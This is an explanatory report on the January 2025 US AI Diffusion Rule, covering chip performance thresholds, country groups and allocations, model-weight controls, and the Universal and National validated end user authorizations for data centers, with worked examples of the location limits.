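# The Universal and National Validated End User Authorizations in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

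## How the January 2025 rule controlled AI chips

The AI diffusion rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was a January 2025 US export regulation on the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of commercial technology, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to send these chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for different countries and buyers. Two standing approvals, the Universal and National Validated End User authorizations, offered the most to companies that wanted to build large data centers outside a group of close allies. Most of the rule never took effect in practice because BIS announced its rescission in May 2025 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's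 client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), told its officers not to enforce it.

### Export licenses, and how a control on China became worldwide

An export license is a government's permission for a named seller to send a stated quantity of an item to a named recipient. Most goods leave the United States without one. BIS keeps a list of items with military or other sensitive uses, and the regulations set out which destinations require a license for each item and how officials will judge an application. Under a presumption of approval, officials expect to grant the license unless they find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, and under a policy of denial the applicant has almost no chance of doing so. The regulations also contain license exceptions,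 which are standing permissions for any transaction that meets certain conditions. A validated end user (VEU) is a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance and that may receive listed items without a license for each shipment.

These controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. A license requirement can cover reexport from one foreign country to another and transfer within a single country. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, it can also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Without those rules, a control on AI chips would have little effect, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

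In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) traces the controls to October 2022, when it began to require licenses for sending certain advanced chips, and some of the equipment for making them, to China. Its stated concern was that China would use them to modernize its military, design weapons and run mass surveillance. In October 2023 BIS revised the technical thresholds and extended the requirement to more countries. It also began to require a license, wherever the chips were going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. During 2024 BIS added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need and, in October, created a program under which vetted data centers could receive chips without individual licenses.

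All of these measures rested on the finding that even a small number of advanced chips could help particular foreign militaries and intelligence services. The January 2025 rule addressed a different concern, the accumulation of large numbers of chips in any country. Training the most capable AI models requires large clusters of chips, and BIS expected developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. Controlling where those clusters can be built gives some control over who can train such models. BIS also cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where the earlier controls did not apply. A worldwide license requirement would at least let the agency see where the chips went.

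BIS acknowledged that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad and that foreign companies might find valuable uses for AI that American ones would miss. The rule's exceptions address these reasons for allowing exports, and they account for most of its complexity. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described a shift from simple restrictions on China and a few other countries to a framework that also governed where buyers could put their chips and how they had to guard them.

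### Measuring chips: total processing performance

The rule set nearly all its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. The control list defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate computations. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and it makes up the bulk of the arithmetic in an AI model. The 2 is there because manufacturers by convention count one such computation as two operations. A reader with a datasheet can therefore take the advertised trillions of operations per second and multiply by the number of bits in each input.

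BIS gives the example of a chip at the main threshold of 4,800 TPP, which might perform 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16 = 4,800) or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8 = 4,800). Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length keeps a manufacturer from lowering or raising the score through its choice of format. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts. Many chips also have a higher advertised speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but BIS uses the speed for dense calculations.

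Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS drafted the rule, performs about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 990 × 16 = 15,840, or roughly 15,800. Broadberry's *Reponsible Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025), a server seller's guide for customers, equates the rule's limit for small orders, 26.9 million TPP, with about 1,699 H100s, which gives a similar figure of some 15,830 TPP each. An "H100 equivalent" below means about 15,800 TPP of computing power, whatever chips supply it. A newer chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would count as two H100 equivalents toward a limit.

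One H100 therefore has more than three times the threshold TPP. The worldwide requirement covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters) of 5.92 or higher. The density test covered smaller chips that a buyer could combine to do the work of a large one. BIS was more lenient with chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards. The control did not cover those under 4,800 TPP, and a license exception allowed exports of the more powerful ones to most of the world.

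### The three country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted the world's countries into three groups. The first, which this report calls the allied group, consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it selected these countries because their governments had taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology and their economies would encourage firms to use AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies. It gave no numerical test for either criterion.

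Little changed for companies headquartered in this group. A new license exception allowed them to receive any quantity of advanced chips in any allied country, provided that the buyer signed a one-time certification. The buyer promised not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the group without permission, not to use them in ways that other parts of the export regulations prohibit, and not to rent them to outside companies for training the most capable models. The seller had to file the certificate with BIS only if the buyer's purchases under the exception reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100 equivalents. If a transaction fell outside the exception and needed a license, officials reviewed the application under a presumption of approval.

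The embargoed group, at the other end, consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS left its strict treatment of them unchanged. Applications to send them advanced chips faced a presumption of denial, as did applications from companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent was in the group. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Spain, for example, did not benefit from Spain's place on the allied list.

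Every other country belonged to the middle group. The rule's caps applied to about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), an entry in a tracker of technology regulation. These included India, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and some European Union members, such as Poland and Portugal. Many of them had not needed a license for AI chips before. Under the rule, officials would review license applications with a presumption of approval until the licensed chips in a country reached a fixed total, and under a policy of denial after that.

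A company's group depended on both its headquarters and its location, which could fall in different groups. An Indian company's data center in Sweden could not use the exception for allied buyers, because its parent company was outside the allied group. If it applied for a license, the regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), supports two readings. One paragraph gives a presumption of approval to any shipment into an allied country, but the next applies the middle group's limits to any company headquartered in that group. The same overlap affected an American company building in India, which had an allied headquarters and a middle-group location. This uncertainty gave companies planning large investments a reason to seek something more secure than a license.

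### The country allocation and the exception for small orders

Every middle-group country had the same fixed total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027 combined, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. India, with 1.4 billion people, therefore had the same allocation as Luxembourg, with a few hundred thousand.

The allocation capped the stock of licensed chips in a country and did not renew each year. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward it. Chips that later broke, went missing, moved elsewhere or were resold no longer counted, which made room for others. BIS promised to publish a running total for each country so buyers could see how much of the allocation was left. It set no figure for the years after 2027 and said it would review the matter annually with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

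A government could raise its country's ceiling by up to 100 percent, to about 100,000 H100 equivalents, by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. BIS created a list for countries that had given these assurances, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule. An applicant who wanted more than the allocation could also name the foreign officials the US government should talk to about such assurances.

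The licensing procedure discouraged buyers from reserving capacity early. Each application had to include a purchase order or equivalent contract for the actual quantity, although the order could be conditional on approval. BIS would generally license no more than that quantity. Sellers had to file separately for each country and add up the TPP of every item. A license would normally last one year, whereas most export licenses last four. A company that planned to fill a data center in stages over three years could expect to apply several times, without knowing whether any of the allocation would be left for its later orders.

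Buyers with modest needs could use a license exception for what BIS called low processing performance. It allowed each buyer outside the embargoed group to receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100 equivalents, without a license. BIS counted only licensed chips toward a country's ceiling, so these chips did not reduce the country's remaining allocation. A university or hospital network could build a sizable cluster this way.

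Several conditions made it harder to assemble a large cluster from small orders. The limit applied to purchases from all sellers together. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the "buyer" was the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a corporation could not multiply its quota by founding subsidiaries. Sellers had to ship directly, without distributors, and obtain a statement from the buyer that the order would keep it within the limit. They had to send BIS that statement within 30 days of the export, and notify BIS beforehand of any single shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The main weakness was that much of the check on a buyer's annual total depended on the buyer's own statement.

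A separate exception covered private companies that developed, manufactured or stored the chips. It was meant to keep the rule from disrupting supply chains that pass through middle-group countries. Chips shipped under it did not count toward the allocation either.

### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted the export of certain AI models' weights for the first time. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. BIS argued that a thief could instantly send copies anywhere in the world, so a single leak could be impossible to reverse, and that having the weights makes it easier to remove the safeguards developers build in.

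The control applied to models that had taken 10²⁶ or more computational operations to train and whose developers had not published the weights. BIS chose training computation as a rough proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Its technical notes illustrate the count with a simple network that has N learned parameters. Each piece of training data requires about 2N operations to pass forward through the network and 4N to pass corrections back, so D pieces require 6ND in all. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion pieces of training data.

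Sending such weights to any country required a license, with a presumption of denial if the recipient or its parent company was headquartered outside the allied group. An exception let allied companies hold the weights at home, or in the middle group if the facility there met set security standards. The control did not cover models with published weights, or closed models less capable than the best published one, since there would be no reason to steal a closed model when a better one was free. Customers abroad could still use the most capable models over the internet, because the weights stay on the provider's machines.

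The 10²⁶-operation threshold gives a rough measure of how tight the chip limits were. At their full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, 1,700 H100s would need nearly two years to perform that many operations, and real training runs fall well short of full speed. The exception for small orders therefore kept a single year's purchases far below what a leading developer would use, as BIS intended. The 50,000 H100s in a country's allocation would finish the same run in a little over three weeks at full speed, or about two months at 40 percent of it, so a buyer that received the entire allocation could have trained a model at the threshold. BIS's statement that the allocation would support any model "short of the frontier" holds only if many buyers shared the chips, or if the leading developers soon moved on to much larger runs, as BIS expected them to.

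### The timetable

BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a regulation into effect before collecting comments. The Office of the Federal Register put the text on display on January 10, 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule took effect on January 13 and appeared in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, on January 15.

The rule took effect before its main compliance date of May 15, 2025, which was 120 days after publication and also the deadline for comments. Until then, buyers in countries not covered by the earlier controls could keep importing chips without a license. Shipments already on their way on May 15 had until June 16 to arrive under the old terms. The requirements for baseline data center security, AI-specific cybersecurity practices, and staff vetting did not apply until January 15, 2026.

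The parts of the rule that made exports easier had no such delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains that the license exceptions and authorizations were available from publication so that companies able to move quickly could use them. An operator could apply for validated status in January, four months before it would need a license for the same chips.

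### Why a large operator would want validated status

A company that wanted to put 30,000 H100s into a data center in a middle-group country would need more than 17 years to collect them under the exception for small orders. Under ordinary licenses, the project would use 474 million TPP, or 60 percent of the country's limit through 2027. That would leave too little for a second project of the same size, so whichever operator obtained its licenses first would block the other. Both would also have to compete with every other local buyer that needed more than 1,700 chips a year.

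VEU status took a company out of the competition for its host country's chip allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a fictional "company ABC" on its question-and-answer page. While ABC has no VEU status, every chip that BIS licenses to it counts against the host country's allocation. Once ABC holds the National authorization, it needs no license, and its chips count only against its own quota in that country. By 2027, that quota would be more than six times the country's entire allocation. Chips for a company with the Universal authorization did not count against the country's allocation either. The host government also had reason to welcome VEU status, since a validated operator's data center left the allocation free for everyone else.

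The Bureau of Industry and Security meant the allocation limits to encourage companies to meet the conditions for VEU status, as it wrote in the preamble. Those conditions included security measures that officials could verify. A company from the allied group that built only in allied countries had little use for the status, because the exception for allied buyers already gave it all the chips it wanted. The status mattered to operators planning to build on a large scale in middle-group countries, and which authorization they could seek depended on where they were headquartered. The Universal authorization, for companies from the allied group, covered data centers in many countries under one approval. The National authorization, which was also open to companies from the middle group, covered one country at a time.

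## The 2024 authorization for data centers

The Universal and National authorizations came from the Data Center VEU, a single authorization for data centers that BIS created in October 2024. BIS modeled it on a program it had run since 2007 for companies in China and India, from which it took the review committee, the public list of approved buyers and the promise to admit American inspectors. The older program had had problems because inspections abroad depend on the foreign government's cooperation.

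### The original program of 2007

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created validated end user (VEU) status to make it easier to sell American technology to civilian companies in China while keeping it from the Chinese military. In a press release, BIS (2007) called the companies that would qualify "trusted customers" with a record of responsible civilian use.

Under VEU status, the government reviewed the buyer instead of each sale. Once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed a factory in the regulations, any supplier could ship the approved items there if it first obtained a signed certificate about their use. The preamble to BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) notes that many Chinese buyers had several American suppliers, all of which would benefit from one approval.

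Each approval covered specific items at specific addresses. BIS would not, for example, let a chemical factory receive chipmaking equipment. The buyer had to use the items for civilian purposes at facilities it controlled and needed BIS's permission to pass them on. Exporters reported their shipments once a year, and buyers agreed to let American officials inspect their records and premises. An approval did not expire, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, but BIS could suspend or revoke it.

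The End-User Review Committee, chaired by Commerce and made up of representatives from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decided whether to authorize a company. It needed a unanimous vote to approve a company but only a majority to remove one. The committee had 30 days to decide after its members received a complete application, but the count paused whenever it asked for more information. Some companies feared that a failed application would put them on an unofficial blacklist. In response, BIS stated in the regulation that a refusal would not create a new license requirement or disqualify the company from receiving goods under ordinary licenses.

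BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. They included the Chinese chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation and the Chinese arm of Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Announces Approval of Five Chinese Companies for VEU Program* (2007). The five companies' licensed imports from the United States totaled $54.3 million in 2006, about 18 percent of all licensed US exports to China, according to Commerce Department figures in FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese firms for VEU status*. They had accounted for 150 licenses from 2002 to 2006, about six a year for each company. BIS also opened the program to India that month through its *Authorization Validated End-User* (2007).

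Before the program began, some commenters warned that China's commerce ministry would refuse to let American officials inspect approved companies. BIS replied that it would encourage the Chinese government to cooperate. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Commerce Department still had no agreement with China on these inspections, which the department had described as critical to the program. China had asked the United States not to approve more companies until the two governments agreed on terms, according to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*. The program had also done little for trade. By June 2008, only one of the three approved companies in China's semiconductor industry had received anything under it.

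The program was still small in October 2024, when its list contained ten companies in China and one in India, a General Electric subsidiary. The Chinese factories of two South Korean memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had the broadest approvals. They could receive almost any American item they needed to make memory chips except extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest circuit patterns.

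### Which data centers could apply

BIS's October 2023 controls had extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where companies wanted to build large data centers. BIS issued the Data Center VEU rule on September 30, 2024 (Crosby and López-Casero, 2024). The rule took effect two days later, when the Federal Register (2024) published it. BIS renamed the original program the General VEU and kept it for China and India.

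In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that advanced chips could bring benefits abroad, for example in healthcare and education, if operators kept them in highly trusted data centers. It also presented the program as a way to reduce paperwork for exporters.

A data center could apply if it was in a country that needed a license for advanced AI chips and was not under a US arms embargo. This made the Gulf monarchies eligible and excluded China and Russia. Most American allies were outside the program because they needed no license for these chips at the time, so their data centers had no use for an authorization. The exclusion did not mention Macau, which is not on the arms embargo list even though BIS's chip controls treat it much like China. The diffusion rule later excluded Macau by name.

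The 2024 text did not limit where an applicant could have its headquarters or how many chips it could receive. One approval could cover nearly everything a data center needed that would otherwise require a license, including chips, servers and software. It could not cover items that BIS controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons, or items in the "600 series," a category of military goods.

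BIS was stricter about what happened to the goods after delivery. A company with General VEU status could use its items at any facility under its effective control, but a data center operator could use them only at its own facility. The operator could move chips within the country only to another of its approved sites, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. Each approval covered a single country, so an operator with data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would have needed two.

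### What the application asked for

The review committee and its voting rules stayed the same, so any one of the four departments could still block an applicant. The application became much longer. Applicants to either program had to complete the first part, which covered the company's ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures and dealings with governments or armed forces. They also had to list the items they wanted, with their technical specifications and intended uses.

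The second part was only for data centers. The applicant had to explain why it needed each type of controlled item and disclose any ties to organizations on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties that face special export restrictions, or on its list of military end users. In the preamble, BIS also asked about ties to parties under Treasury or State Department sanctions, but it left this question out of the regulation itself.

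Applicants had to name their current and potential customers unless the law forbade it or similarly exceptional circumstances applied. The 2007 application had no equivalent requirement. A factory generally uses the machines it buys, whereas a data center often rents its computing power to other companies over the internet. A Chinese company could train a model on chips in the Gulf without possessing any, and a review of the chips' owner alone would not reveal this. Applicants also had to submit a technology control plan stating how much computing power each use would require. An operator that ordered far more chips than its stated customers needed would therefore have to explain the difference.

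Applicants had to describe how they would protect every site that would house controlled items, for instance through round-the-clock monitoring or an outside security firm. They also submitted their rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to the machines. Their information security plan covered defenses against intrusion, records of system activity, staff security and incident response. Cloud providers had to add their standard customer settings and explain how they controlled customers' access. Applicants also had to provide the design of their network and name the companies that provided services to it.

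In the regulation, BIS asked applicants to describe these measures but set no minimum standard for them. BIS wrote in the preamble that the cybersecurity plan should include compliance with relevant standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the regulation did not repeat this or identify the standards. The committee could adapt its demands to each site, but operators could not tell in advance how much security would be enough, which made it harder to budget for a data center that might cost billions of dollars. BIS set much more specific security requirements in 2025.

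The supply chain item was unusually strict. According to the Federal Register text, an applicant needed a plan to keep Chinese-origin equipment out of the data center and Chinese vendors out of its supply chain. Read literally, this covered power supplies and cables as well as servers and network equipment, and few data centers could have met it. The preamble referred only to "prohibited" technology and vendors, a much narrower category. BIS did not explain the difference, so an applicant would have had to ask which version the committee would apply.

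The last items concerned the company's export control training and compliance procedures. An officer with authority to bind the company also had to sign a statement that the company would follow the program's rules and allow on-site reviews by American officials.

### Inspections, reports and the host government

Counting the chips in a data center during an inspection does not show what customers have done with them. BIS therefore required operators to report twice a year on their inventory, delivery dates, use of computing power and customers' activities. Companies that reexported items to a data center from another foreign country also had to report every six months. In the original program, only exporters had to file regular reports, once a year.

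BIS would set any further conditions in the approval letter, based on the risks of each case. Its examples included denying access to people who worked for countries or organizations of concern, and limiting the computing power the operator could provide to them. Two operators in the same country could therefore have had different obligations. The rule did not require BIS to publish the letters.

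The regulation also required the committee to consider the export controls of the country where the data center would be located, and that country's support for the international agreements that coordinate such controls. BIS added in the preamble that the review would include whether the host country had given the US government assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A company that wanted the status would need its national government to approach the Commerce and State Departments about these assurances.

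This made approval depend partly on diplomacy. An operator with excellent security could fail to gain approval because its host government had not made the necessary promises, and a government could delay a favored local company's competitor by approaching Washington only on the local company's behalf. But an agreement with the host government could settle in advance whether American officials could inspect the site, the issue that had held up the program in China. BIS did not mention that experience in its explanation, but the new procedure addressed the weakness GAO had found.

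BIS's wording was less clear for an operator building outside its home country. The preamble referred first to the "host country" and then to the applicant's "national government," terms that refer to different governments if an American company builds in the United Arab Emirates. The purpose of the assurances suggests that BIS meant the Emirati government, since it would control inspectors' access to the site.

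### No approvals on the public record

There is no public record of a data center receiving approval under the 2024 rule. Suppliers could not use the authorization until the approved operator's name appeared on the list in the regulations, and every entry on the list BIS published with the rule was for the General VEU. BIS expected only about ten applications.

The lack of approvals is weak evidence that the requirements were too strict. The rule took effect on October 2, 2024, only 103 days before the diffusion rule did. In that time an operator would have had to prepare its security plans, identify its customers and persuade its host government to open talks with the United States. The committee's 30-day period would begin only after all four departments had received the complete application. An operator that started work in October could easily still have been preparing its application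 when BIS changed the program.

### Why BIS split the authorization

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described the January 2025 changes as an update to the Data Center VEU. BIS kept the interagency review and the basic application, and continued to list approved companies in the regulations and exclude countries under a US arms embargo. *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), a Census Bureau notice to exporters about the codes for the two authorizations, records one change that made the application easier. The 2024 question for data centers covered dealings with any government or military organization, which for a large American cloud company would have included its Pentagon contracts. The revised question covered only such organizations in the embargoed countries.

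*Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (Mince, 2025) says that BIS divided the authorization because different parties may own, secure and use the same data center. For example, one company might own the chips and rent space in a building that a second company guards, while a third company trains models on the chips. The 2024 application seemed to be designed for a single operator that could supply all the required information, but the chips' owner might know little about the guards, and the landlord might know nothing about the customers. It was also unclear whether a company in rented space could apply, because the items had to be used at the operator's "own facility".

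The diffusion rule made the owner of the computing capacity the applicant for both authorizations. If the owner could not itself certify everything in the application, it had to identify the other companies involved in running the data center. BIS could therefore hold one company responsible, even though others would carry out some of the duties.

BIS likely created two authorizations because the diffusion rule reached much further than the 2024 rule. Once exports of advanced chips to nearly every country required a license, a company building around the world would have needed dozens of approvals under the country-by-country system of 2024. The Universal authorization let companies from the allied group avoid these repeated approvals. The division of roles within a data center is a good reason to specify who should apply, but a single authorization could have named the chips' owner as the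 applicant just as easily.

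## The Universal authorization

The Universal authorization let a company install advanced chips in data centers in most of the world, on the condition that it kept most of its AI computing power in the United States and the other allied countries.

### Who could hold it

A company qualified if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in the allied group. The Singapore subsidiary of an American company could therefore apply through its parent. Read literally, the "or" also made an Irish company with an Indian parent eligible, even though it could not have used the license exception for allied buyers to equip a data center in Ireland. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably did not intend this, since the preamble elsewhere describes the authorization as available to companies headquartered in the allied countries.

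The likely applicants were the largest American cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), a commentary from the day BIS released the rule. In *America Last* (2025), an attack on the rule, the cloud company Oracle counted itself among those that would have to apply. Some foreign companies and companies that weren't cloud providers could also apply, for example a French telecom company or a social media company that wanted data centers for its own use.

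If the owner of the chips hired another company to operate them, the regulation required the operator to hold the Universal authorization too. This could have ruled out some partnerships with local firms, such as an American company hiring an Emirati firm to run its chips in the United Arab Emirates, because the Emirati firm could not qualify. The preamble requires only that the operator have "a VEU authorization," so National status might have been enough, but BIS did not reconcile the two versions.

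Approval was more predictable than under the 2024 program. BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days and not to add any condition to the original approval beyond its published guidelines. Applicants no longer had to list their customers, and they did not need an agreement between the United States and each host government. They still had to meet the ownership and security conditions, and BIS called the application process "intensive."

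### One approval for many countries

A holder could build anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, counts 23 such countries. *New BIS License Types* explains that a supplier would enter the same code, C76, in its export filing whether it was shipping to Poland, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates.

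The company had to notify BIS of each new data center's address 180 days before the first shipment. BIS would then add the site to the public list that suppliers consult, although the company could ask for the list to show a corporate address instead. The company did not have to wait for the update, because it could show suppliers its approval letter. Large data centers take much longer than six months to plan and build, so a company that sent its notice early would have lost little time.

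The company also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another or building in a country it had not named before. BIS could require a license for the move or set extra conditions for entering the new country, so its promise to add nothing to the guidelines covered only the original application. BIS could also withdraw the company's permission to operate in a country if the host government or the United States ended an agreement between them about the chips.

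Under the October 2023 controls, the Emirati technology company G42 obtained Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner. Such deals seemed too cumbersome to repeat country by country, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and U.S. officials wanted American cloud companies to control access to the chips. A single approval would let a company they had already vetted do this in many countries.

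### The location limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, the guidelines that every validated data center company had to follow. A holder "cannot transfer or install more than 25% of its total AI computing power" outside the allied group, or more than 7% of the total in any single country outside the group. A holder headquartered in the United States also cannot place more than 50% outside the United States.

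BIS wrote these limits as maximums, but summaries of the rule often restate them as minimums of 75 percent in the allied group and, for an American company, 50 percent at home. The United States belongs to the allied group, so chips located there count toward both minimums. An American company that used each limit in full would have half its computing power at home, a quarter in other allied countries and a quarter in the middle group. If it built nothing in the other allied countries, it would need 75 percent at home, because the middle group could hold at most 25 percent.

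Unlike American companies, companies from other allied countries did not have to keep a minimum share of their chips at home. A Japanese company could put all its chips in Canada and Norway, or three quarters of them there and the rest in countries in the middle group.

Because of the 7 percent limit per country, a holder would need sites in at least four middle-group countries to use its full 25 percent share. Three countries at the maximum would account for only 21 percent.

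BIS applied the 25 and 7 percent limits to holders "headquartered in" allied countries and the 50 percent limit to holders headquartered in the United States, but a company could qualify through its parent alone. The Singapore subsidiary of an American company could therefore have argued that none of the limits applied to it. The argument would probably have failed, because BIS stated in the preamble that the limits apply to all Universal holders.

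### What counted toward the limits, and when

BIS based the percentages on the combined TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its subsidiaries and its parent companies owned worldwide. A company therefore could not avoid the limits by putting its foreign chips in a separate subsidiary. This definition could also help an applicant, because a cloud division could count its parent's chips toward the total.

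Only chips above the main control threshold counted toward the location limits. BIS used the same threshold for the country caps, and Nvidia's H20, a less powerful AI chip, fell below it, according to *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a critique of the rule by the research firm Rhodium Group. A holder could therefore install any number of H20s in the middle group without using up its share, but buying H20s for its American data centers would not have increased its total.

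Rented chips did not count, because the definition depended on ownership. For example, a U.S. AI developer that rented 200,000 H100s in Texas and owned 20,000 in Malaysia would have had all its counted computing power in one middle-group country. To stay within the limits, it could have bought chips in the United States or rented the Malaysian chips instead of owning them.

The location limits applied to a company's chips regardless of how or when it had obtained them. Unlike the country allocations, they had no exemption for chips that arrived before 2025, so a company with large existing data centers in the middle group would start with part of its share already in use. Chips that arrived under an ordinary license or the exception for small orders also counted, so a holder that reached its limit in India could not use licenses to exceed it and keep its status in good standing.

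BIS was less clear about the timing. It measured the 50 percent limit on the dates when holders had to report their chips, February 1 and August 1. An American company whose next domestic data center would open in July could let its share at home fall below half in May, as long as it had recovered by August 1. BIS gave no measurement date for the middle group's limits, so on a strict reading a company had to comply with them at every delivery.

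A company could also cross a limit without sending any chips abroad. If it scrapped old chips in the United States, its total would shrink and its foreign share would rise. BIS prohibited companies from transferring or installing chips beyond the limits, so scrapping chips might not have been a violation by itself. But the company could not have added chips in the countries concerned until its share fell back within the limit.

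BIS would have struggled to check the totals. It could have compared a company's foreign chips with export records, but most of the total would have been chips in the United States, which a company can buy without an export filing. BIS would have had to rely on audits and the holder's own reports, and a company that overstated its domestic total could have sent more chips abroad. This difficulty supports the advice of CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that supported the rule's main aims, that officials match any revision of the rule to their capacity to enforce it.

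### The limits for a large cloud company

If a company owns T H100 equivalents, it can place at most 0.25T in the middle group and at most 0.07T in any one country in that group. An American company must keep at least 0.50T in the United States. The table applies these formulas to American companies of different sizes.

| Total owned (H100 equivalents) | Minimum in the United States | Maximum in the middle group | Maximum in one middle-group country |
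|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 7,000 |
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 | 35,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 |
| 1,430,000 | 715,000 | 357,500 | about 100,000 |

Suppose that a company with 1,000,000 H100 equivalents has 70,000 in India and wants to expand there to 100,000. Adding only those 30,000 would raise India's share of the new total to 9.7 percent, above the 7 percent limit. To stay within the limit, the company would need a total of about 1.43 million (100,000 ÷ 0.07), so it would have to add nearly 400,000 H100 equivalents outside India, or about 13 for each one it adds in India.

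Some of that growth would have to be in the United States. Half of 1.43 million is about 714,000, so a company that began with exactly 500,000 there would need to add at least 214,000. It could put the remaining 185,000 or so in other allied countries, or partly in other middle-group countries if it stayed within the 25 percent limit.

The Universal authorization was therefore most useful to the largest companies. A holder needed a total of about 714,000 H100 equivalents before it could place 50,000 in one country, which was the entire country allocation. A company with 100,000 could place 7,000 in a country, roughly what it could receive there in four years under the exception for small orders. A National holder's quota did not depend on its size and would reach about 320,000 H100 equivalents per country in 2027. A Universal holder would have needed a total of nearly 4.6 million to place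 that many in one country.

### What BIS wanted from the limits

BIS did not explain in the preamble why it chose 25, 7 and 50 percent. The Carnegie Endowment describes a compromise that would let American companies keep making large investments in most of the world without a license for each project, while keeping most of the world's computing power in the United States and its closest partners. Officials also did not want the companies to move American computing power to countries that were neither democracies nor allies.

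The limits alone would not have stopped holders from training advanced models in middle-group countries. At 40 percent of their full speed, 70,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the control on model weights, in about six weeks. BIS therefore required holders, as a separate condition, to get its permission before training such models there. Holders could still run finished models for customers on their chips in those countries.

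The location limits were probably meant to protect against that condition failing. A company's promise about how it will use its chips offers little protection if the company breaks it or a host government seizes the data center. Under the limits, a single middle-group government could seize at most 7 percent of any holder's computing power. It would also have less leverage over a company with most of its chips elsewhere.

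This protection applied to each company separately. Five companies with 1,000,000 H100 equivalents each could place a total of 350,000 in Malaysia, which is 7 percent of their combined computing power but seven times the country's allocation for ordinary licenses. The limits capped a country's share of the holders' chips, but not the number it could receive. The number allowed also rose automatically as companies grew, whereas BIS would have had to revise the fixed country allocations to keep up with the industry.

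### Foreign growth and construction at home

The limits could make a company's expansion abroad depend on whether it found enough electricity and building sites at home. Rhodium Group called the design "highly interventionist" and argued that its ratios and caps defied market logic in some cases. A cloud company normally chooses a site based on power supply, costs and distance from customers, but a company at its limit in India would also have had to consider whether its next data center in Virginia would open on time.

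An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling. The 400,000 H100 equivalents that the company in the example needs outside India would therefore use more than half a gigawatt if they were all H100s, comparable to the output of a mid-sized power plant. The Carnegie Endowment commentary argued that the rule made sense only if the United States also reformed its energy policy and permitting, so that companies could build the domestic data centers the rule assumed.

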